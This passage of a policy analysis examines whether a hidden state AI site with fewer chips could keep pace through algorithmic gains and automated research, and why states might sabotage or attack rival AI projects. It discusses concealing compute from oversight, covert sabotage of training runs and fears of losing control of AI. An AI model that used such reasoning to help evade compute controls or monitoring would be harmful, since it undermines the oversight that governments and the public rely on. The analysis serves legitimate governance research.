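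Better training data can also bring real gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with Qwen3, a later Chinese model trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 is better at the skills people test, though it probably knows less about obscure internet forums.

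Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better training methods. They trained small models on different combinations of published methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and methods cut it by a factor of only about 15, well below the 44 that multiplying the two would give. A 15-fold reduction over six years is 1.57x a year, the lowest rate among the recent estimates.

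There are good reasons to think this figure is too low for large projects. The experiment's biggest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. The experiment also left out artificial data and training after the first stage, and its tests were fairly easy.

Good data would suit a hidden site well, because a state can collect and prepare it elsewhere and copy it in without adding chips. But most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same pool of web pages, and better selection can bring only limited gains. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection helps small models more than large ones.

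### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. The clearest example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

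They then extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by modern standards, the gain over a decade might be only 20 times, less than the 32 times they attribute to hardware.

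Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extrapolate from experiments using 10¹⁸ FLOP or less to about 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also say that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the difference.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the time xAI took to train Grok 4 on about 100,000. That is almost 4,000 times the amount that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of leading models in 2023, so the site is large enough to benefit fully from the improvements they studied. It could miss out on future improvements that only help in much larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once a developer lacks the compute to use them. If progress increasingly depended on having more compute, the compute a small site needs for a given capability would fall more slowly than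 the published rates imply.

Reasoning models also complicate the comparison because they work through a problem at length before answering, which improves the results but uses more compute each time they are run. Scher counts only training compute, and argues that running costs are usually small compared with what a malicious group could spend. His critic replied that they matter for economically useful work. They would certainly matter at a hidden site, where the same limited stock of chips would have to train the model and run it.

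### Shrinking a site from 100,000 to 10,000

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, that compute takes ln F / ln g years to fall by a factor of F. At 3x a year, a tenfold fall takes 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months. The table applies this formula to a site that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and 100 megawatts today, assuming the training run always takes the same time.

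| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until 10,000 H100-equivalents are enough | Months until 10 megawatts are enough, using the newest chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 61 | 30 |
| 3x | 25 | 18 |
| 6x | 15 | 12 |
| 10x | 12 | 10 |
| 16x | 10 | 9 |
| 60x | 7 | 6 |

Better chips reduce the power a site needs but don't change the number of H100-equivalents it needs. The last column multiplies the yearly fall in compute by the 1.6-fold yearly gain in performance per watt cited earlier. If compute needs fall 3-fold a year, for example, power needs fall 4.8-fold a year. After 25 months, when 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough, the newest chips would provide that much computing power using less than 4 megawatts.

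This second saving requires a secret site to obtain new chips without leaving a trail. If it kept its original chips, it would benefit only from better methods and data. New chips also matter less when methods improve quickly. They bring the 10-megawatt site forward by about seven months if methods improve 3x a year, but by no more than a month at 60x.

The calculation covers only the final training run. The number of chips needed for experiments and running models may not fall at the same rate. Based on Epoch AI's range of 2x to 50x a year, a state that knew only the published estimates could expect the tenfold reduction to take anywhere from about seven months to more than three years.

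Extending the trend much further is speculative. If the compute needed fell tenfold every year, a capability that requires 100,000 chips now would require only one in five years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. But the largest fall for one capability in any of these studies was 8,000-fold, which Mertens and colleagues found for a low test score. Small models may never be able to acquire the abilities governments worry about most.

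### The frontier moves on

Every improvement in efficiency lets more developers afford to reach a given capability and lets each developer achieve more with the compute it already has. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Because of the performance effect, the developer with the most compute tends to discover a new capability first.

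Leaders also keep adding compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With fixed compute, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year. A site that never added compute would therefore fall about 0.25 units further behind each year, even with the leaders' newest methods.

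A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would also start well behind, because Colossus 2 has about 110 times as many. If both sites used the same methods and devoted all their chips to a training run of the same length, the smaller site's model would be 0.168 × ln 110, or 0.8 units, behind by the formula above. That is nearly one and a half times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This estimate is rough because it extends a relationship measured on Llama models to much larger training runs.

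Mertens and colleagues attach even more importance to compute at the frontier, attributing 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to it. They think no company or country is likely to keep a dominant position without superior access to chips. Their figure may be somewhat too high. The best early model in their comparison is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4 in the same period. Starting from a weaker model makes the later growth in compute look larger.

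How much a small hidden site should worry other states therefore depends on what they fear. If they fear a particular ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the site becomes dangerous once it can train a model with that ability, even if the leading models can do far more. If they fear that a rival will overtake them, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is much less alarming, unless its AI systems can speed up research enough to make up for having fewer chips.

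## Could recursive self-improvement run at a hidden site?

A hidden site could probably run recursive self-improvement, but it would be more likely to trail an open project than to overtake it. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments. To get ahead, it would need AI researchers that can manage without many large experiments, and a leader that is slow to automate its own research. Economists disagree about how much research depends on experiments, and the evidence from 2026 is inconclusive.

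### Where the loop needs chips

Each round of recursive self-improvement starts when researchers, whether people or AI systems, propose changes to a model's design, training data or training procedure. They test each change by training models with it, often at a small scale, and use the changes that worked in a full training run. The new model then helps with the research, and if it is better at this than its predecessor, the next round goes faster.

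Recursive self-improvement takes inference compute (used to run finished models) for the AI researchers, experimental compute to test their ideas, and training compute for the full training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and eight colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research and development compute on final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% on experiments. AI researchers probably used little compute in 2024, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share going to its internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The size of that share is not publicly known.

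A hidden site would have to divide one stock of chips among all three uses. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have the equivalent of only 10,000 for its final training runs. Training a good model is therefore much easier than discovering how to train a better one.

### When software alone could speed up progress

Much of the case for a software-only acceleration comes from Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement takes more work to find.

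The returns parameter, r, compares these two effects. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the last, but the site can run 2^r times as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

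At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the eleventh takes four times as long as the first. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research centre GovAI puts efficiency growth at about 2.5x a year and growth in research staff at about 2.4x. That gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He also lists earlier estimates, including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. The ranges for most of these estimates include 1, so we can't tell from them whether progress would speed up or slow down.

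Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress makes r uncertain too. With the same growth in staff, r would be 0.8 if efficiency doubled each year and 2.7 if it rose tenfold. The higher figure is probably too high for frontier models, because some of the fastest measured progress comes from copying stronger models.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, also considers the initial speed-up from automation, how far software is from its limits, and how much it helps to add researchers working in parallel. A high r could still bring only a short burst of progress if software were already close to its limits.

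MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a broader argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Once there is about as much AI labour as human labour, total research effort would therefore grow much faster, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

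A hidden site with a fixed stock of chips would miss part of the growth in AI capabilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the best models were improving as if training compute grew more than thirtyfold a year, but a factor of 4.5 came from using more physical compute. The site would keep only the gains from better methods, about ninefold a year on their figures. That combines a threefold gain in training efficiency with another threefold gain, which Anthropic informally estimates, from improvements after the first stage of training.

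Tadepalli doubts that research effort can be reduced to a single quantity. If it could, a large enough group of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI takes over more kinds of research task and also needs less compute for each. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same chips over more work, which would be a serious problem at a small site.

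He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress took off in 49% of the runs, a figure he warns against reading as a probability. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. Progress took off in none of the runs in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so even the runs where progress took off don't address the main objection to a software-only acceleration.

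### Experiments as a bottleneck

The objection is that someone eventually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Good researchers can need fewer experiments by choosing them carefully and learning more from small ones, but nobody knows how few would be enough.

Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. This is the percentage by which companies increase their compute per researcher when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so more AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips brings research output closer and closer to a ceiling.

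Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into a model of progress:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute and L is research labour, including AI labour. F combines K and L into effective research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ shows how past discoveries affect later ones, and λ shows how much is lost when researchers work in parallel.

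If the elasticity is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ > 1, which is the same as r > 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1, which means that discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed human staff could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so in their view, whether software alone could be enough depends largely on the elasticity.

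They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model, which uses estimated total research compute, gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of leading models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

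The same history can support both results because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages while models became much larger. Companies bought far more compute per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for researchers' labor. But an experiment close to the size of a leading model became more expensive, even though each calculation cost less. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to these experiments, as they would if researchers could not work without them.

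Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant over time, and they concede that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They took the one-third ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs.

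Better use of small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If a test with a thousandth of the compute reliably predicted the full-size result, a laboratory could run a thousand tests with the compute of one full-size run. AI systems might become better than human researchers at making such predictions. They can also improve software that takes little compute to test, such as the code that runs calculations on a chip. A small site could do this work well, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that some of these gains are limited. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. They expect growth spurts that end when AI can't help with the remaining problems.

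### How much research AI does in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI does much more of their research than it did a year ago. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a person a few days | OpenAI's goal reached by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Research work AI completed under only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
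| Code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain for Anthropic's technical staff | About 4x | Anthropic's staff, describing their own work |
| Productivity gain for technical workers | 1.4x to 2x | Workers' own estimates in a METR survey |
| Length of task Claude Mythos Preview can complete half the time | At least 16 hours of skilled human work | METR's tests |

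OpenAI calls its system an "automated research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which every category of research activity has increased since January, though more activity need not mean faster progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets OpenAI's published figure of 3.1 workdays as the amount of work handed to AI agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing. OpenAI's chief scientist takes the acceleration seriously enough to want the industry to slow down voluntarily, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

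Anthropic based its 26% figure on a list of 378 kinds of research task, each rated for automation and weighted by the staff time spent on it. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes a benchmark in which AI systems rerun the analysis behind a published paper. Their success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a known result is easier than choosing what to study next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become the bottleneck.

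Cunningham and colleagues try to use such reports to test whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, it has grown by about 9% per point. Growth of 15% per point would have meant a roughly tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

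That conclusion depends on their assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold instead, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the reported 9% would exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would be only about 4% a point, below even the lower threshold. On this calculation, a sustained acceleration looks unlikely so far but can't be ruled out.

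Rivals also might not notice when self-improvement took off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller improvements in the next round. The loop can start amplifying itself before progress visibly accelerates, and this need not happen at any particular level of capability. Rivals might therefore not know whether this had happened, even if they knew exactly how capable the hidden site's latest model was.

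### A hidden site with a tenth of the chips

Suppose an open project has a million H100-equivalents for research and a hidden site has 100,000. The open project's current staff count as one unit of labour and its current experiments as one unit of testing, and together they produce one unit of research a year. The hidden site automates its research first. Its AI researchers do ten times as much work as the open project's current staff, but it can run only a tenth as many experiments.

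Under a strong bottleneck, labour can't replace experiments, so whichever is scarcer sets the amount of research. For a weak bottleneck, the table uses Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of 2.58 and gives labour (L) and experiments (E) equal weight:

Research = (½E^0.612 + ½L^0.612)^1.633

| Project | Experiments | Labour | Research a year, strong bottleneck | Research a year, weak bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
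| Open project before automation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Hidden site with 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Open project after automation | 1 | 100 | 1 | 35 |

The larger hidden site does a tenth as much research as the open project if the bottleneck is strong, however many AI researchers it runs, and three and a half times as much if the bottleneck is weak. At that higher rate, the site could make up a one-year deficit in about five months if each unit of research brought a year's progress. But once the open project automated too, it would again do ten times as much research as the larger hidden site. The smaller hidden site would be behind even before the open project automated.

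The number of AI researchers is invented, and a larger number would make the hidden site look better if the bottleneck is weak. The tenfold difference would remain once both projects had automated their research, because the open project has more chips and could run ten times as many AI researchers.

If the hidden site and the leader automated AI research at the same moment with the same model, the site would need up to ten times as long to make the same discoveries. The delay would be shorter if large research teams duplicated much of their work. For example, if ten times as many researchers and experiments sped up progress only about threefold, the site would take about three times as long. A limit to software progress would also help the site, because the leader would eventually run out of improvements and the site could catch up on methods, though it would still have fewer chips to run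 them on.

The site could run more experiments by testing ideas on smaller models, but it might then miss methods that help only at larger scale.

### What the project needs at the start

The comparison assumes that the hidden site begins with the leader's best model and methods. A state with its own leading open project could copy the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, to the hidden site. Another state would have to train a model, use a published one or steal one. The strength of the whole loop depends partly on how good this first model is. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A site that started with an older model would have less capable AI researchers, as well as fewer of them.

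A hidden site would also need the methods behind the model, because a team can run a model from its weights but can't learn from them how to train its successor. Staff from an open project could bring unpublished methods that the team would otherwise have to use some of its few experiments to rediscover.

For now, a hidden site would also need many skilled people. About three-quarters of Anthropic's research work still needs people to do more than supervise at a high level. A state would have to move experienced researchers into the secret project, which would increase the chance that one of them talked. More complete automation would reduce this risk.

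Unlike a hidden project, an open one can also sell access to its models and spend the income on chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, this economic loop adds to the software loop, so an open project might keep accelerating even when software alone could not sustain the acceleration. A hidden site would depend on its government for money, and every new delivery of chips would increase the risk of discovery.

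The hidden site would have its best chance of overtaking the open project if the open project stopped. A pause, an agreement or an attack could hold back the open project while the hidden site continued, and the site would then eventually close the gap even with a tenth of the leader's research effort.

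## Why might a state attack a rival's AI project?

A state might attack a rival's AI project if it expects the project to shift power against it and can't trust the rival's promises about how it will use that power. Both the trailing and the leading country can reason this way, though they fear different things. Hidden sites make the decision harder, so suppose for now that each side can see the other's data centres and knows roughly what they are used for.

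### Promises the stronger side need not keep

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise, so the declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in this way. Fearon also attributed some wars to states bluffing about strengths their rivals can't see, a problem that matters more when training sites are hidden.

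In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If the follower attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything, and each side loses c by fighting, so attacking is worth 50 − c to the follower. If it waits a year, the leader will have better AI and the follower's chance of winning will change to p. The leader can try to prevent an attack now by giving up all of the first year's 10. That leaves 90 to divide, and the leader will concede at most 90p + c of it, because it would rather fight than concede more. Peace is therefore worth at most 10 + 90p + c to the follower.

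| Follower's chance of winning after a year | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Most the follower could get from peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | 40 | 56 | A deal is possible |
| 5% | 10 | 40 | 24.5 | The follower attacks |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 34.5 | A deal is possible |

In the middle row, both sides would do better under a binding deal that gave the follower 45 of the 100 over the ten years. The leader would willingly promise this, but a year later it would have no reason to keep its promise. In the last row, the follower's prospects are just as poor, but the losses from war are now too high for an attack to be worthwhile.

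A state could lose far less by sabotaging a rival's data centre than by going to war, though sabotage would only postpone the shift in power. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a state with almost nothing to lose from such an attack has little reason not to try it, even when it will probably fail.

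AI could make the commitment problem unusually severe. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any American promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained an unrivalled position, because the usual international pressures would no longer work on it. He considers building the promise into the AI itself, with rules that would forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any successor without the same rules. He suspects that the United States would be reluctant to accept such strict limits.

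A dominant United States might still leave China alone, since a confrontation would use up resources, disrupt trade and perhaps expose American cities to any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons. But if the Chinese government relied on this, it would be staking its survival on a prediction about American interests.

### The follower's motive and the leader's

A state that expects to stay close behind a rival has little reason to attack it. Mueller suggests that China might let American companies be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Under this strategy, China would copy what it could through espionage and try to put the technology to better use, so attacking the American projects would destroy work it hoped to exploit.

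This strategy depends on the gap staying small. Delaney points out that China might have too few chips to compete even if it had the same models, and recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability. The follower would attack because it fears the leader will use that gap to shut it out for good. Hendrycks and colleagues think a first-mover advantage might last for years or even indefinitely, and that superintelligence could speed up all later military innovation.

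A state might also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. This fear could justify an attack even if the leader had no wish to dominate anyone, and promises of good behaviour would do little to ease it. A country that is ahead could also attack a rival's reckless project for the same reason.

The leader's motive to keep its lead is strongest once it has AGI and a rival is close to getting it. The follower is then the rising power, and the leader is the one that can't trust promises about the future. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

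Burdette and Demelash (2025) compare the two motives using three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge war to be unlikely overall, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. This is a little surprising, because most writing about AI deterrence concerns the follower. A plausible explanation is that a state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether AGI is powerful, and may be able to use it to make an attack easier or more effective. A follower has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that may already be stronger.

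### Beliefs that raise the risk

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes from a later version of their paper: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, how much the state would lose by taking them, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. The first and third vary in the invented example above. The fourth matters because a shift in power is dangerous only if the rival is likely to use that power against the state. Few people in Britain, for example, would expect an American lead in AI to end in an invasion.

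Researchers find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if leaders also expect these changes to come quickly and think the first country with AGI will keep its advantage. Leaders could act on these beliefs even if they were false.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on sessions of a RAND exercise in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to an apparent AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is some evidence that such beliefs affect decisions, but participants in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their choices, and a more aggressive response need not mean an attack.

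Import AI describes a dilemma this creates for people who advise governments. Leaders need to understand what powerful AI might do, but convincing them that it will decide the balance of power could make them more willing to attack. Keeping them uncertain may not be safer. In the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the greater danger, because states might misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more transparent progress could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

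### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on the motive to attack. They argue that if one state had superintelligence, it would threaten every other state's survival, whether or not its owner could control it. They also regard AI projects as relatively easy to spy on and sabotage, and very hard to protect. They therefore think a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would have to expect rivals to disable its project, and that a single rival that found the risk unacceptable would be enough. In their view, states that understood this would not make the attempt.

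Rivals can respond in escalating ways, starting with espionage, then covert sabotage that makes a model train badly, then open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The most severe response is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers and needs no treaty. To keep it stable, the paper proposes that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The idea of leaving data centres unfortified comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States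 and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles.

The claim that MAIM already exists is only partly convincing. Large AI projects are probably vulnerable to sabotage now, but vulnerability deters only those who expect an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and judge that AI clearly lacks four: a shared understanding of how the deterrent works, a clear line that an enemy must not cross, a clear view of the enemy's approach to that line, and certainty about who attacked. They consider it uncertain whether AI meets the other three, which are forces that survive a first attack, retaliation that works, and weapons that stay under control.

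Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, makes a more basic criticism of the nuclear comparison. During the Cold War, each side kept weapons that would survive a first strike, so neither could expect to gain by attacking. Under MAIM, both sides instead stand ready to strike first.

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described.

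The same numbers imply a 42% chance of attacks causing that much delay, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The 25% headline figure excludes this last case, which is the most dangerous. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that an attack could be fairly likely even if MAIM usually failed to restrain anyone. They don't necessarily conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, since Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage.

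### Fear of retaliation

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would take a serious risk by attacking the other's data centres. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, in which the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

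Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), an assessment of MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, argues that neither side could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats that argument.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can limit themselves to less escalatory actions, such as covert sabotage. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might not know that anyone had attacked it. Delaney adds that a state could begin with minor attacks to show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

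Mueller's analysis supports part of this reply. Nuclear threats probably do a good deal to prevent large attacks, but he is sure that below some level, a limited or ambiguous attack would carry little risk of a nuclear response, though nobody knows in advance where that level is. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race. Mueller compares the exchange to giving up a rook to take the opponent's queen, because the follower would lose a weaker AI project than the leader would.

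The risk of retaliation therefore makes a major strike much less attractive than covert sabotage. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on attacks large enough to stop a determined project. If small attacks couldn't do this, a follower would have to choose between threatening small attacks, which would be credible but achieve little, and threatening larger ones, which its rival might not believe it would carry out. How well small attacks would work depends on how long they delay the project.

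### No clear moment to strike

A government might not know which step in a rival's AI development should prompt an attack, because that development is a series of small improvements rather than a single, recognisable event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". The leader could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, without any single step seeming to justify a war.

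In a comment under their essay, someone writing as a co-author of the MAIM paper proposes a red line that a state would cross by setting thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. The commenter expects such a project to run for months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it, and thinks diplomats could refine the line over time.

A rival could watch for when AI does all of a company's research, but automation is gradual. A rival that planned to act then would have to decide whether 80% or 95% was close enough, relying on company figures that outsiders can't check.

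Delaney replies instead that an unclear line can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty probably makes it more careful. The comparison is less reassuring for AI. NATO can wait to see whether a Russian pilot who has gone too far turns back, but the follower in a race to superintelligence might lose its chance to act if it waited.

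Mazarr argues that if the leader reached superintelligence before an attack came, it might be able to prevent the attack. A follower that believed this would want to strike early, when it had the least evidence of what the project could do. Rehman and colleagues warn that both countries would watch each other obsessively and could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr expects superintelligence to develop gradually and at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries will need testing and factories will need building, so he doubts there will be a single moment when one country can impose its will on the others. If he is right, a state will find it hard to choose when to attack a rival's AI project, but it will also have less reason to attack.

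### Leaders who doubt the technology

A follower would attack out of fear only if its leaders believed that AI could make their country powerless. CNAS reports that AGI is rising among the Chinese government's AI priorities, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the guiding aim. Delaney notes that influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese officials' views suggest that the officials expect a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model.

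Even leaders who took the danger seriously might hesitate to attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and bombing a data centre as an outrage. To justify an attack, a leader would have to be very confident in a forecast about a technology that has never existed.

Delaney replies that strategic thinking can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction, for example, would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. The taboo against attacking data centres may already be weaker than when he and Wildeford wrote. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iran was responding to a military operation, not trying to stop an AI project, and it was not attacking the territory of a nuclear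 power. The strikes show that a state at war will target data centres, but they are little evidence of whether a state would start a war over them.

Leaders' doubts about AI are a weak safeguard because they could disappear just as the danger grew. If automated research produced sudden, obvious gains, sceptical leaders would have to revise their views in a hurry, and they might have no agreed procedures for judging the threat or talking to the other side. However, CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

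### What a lead could win against nuclear weapons

Fearon, whose work helped explain why a state might attack before it declines, doubts that AGI would cause a decline large enough to justify an attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons have made a country's ability to defend itself less dependent on its resources. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Despite its superiority in wealth, soldiers and warheads, the United States has not forced North Korea to give up those forces.

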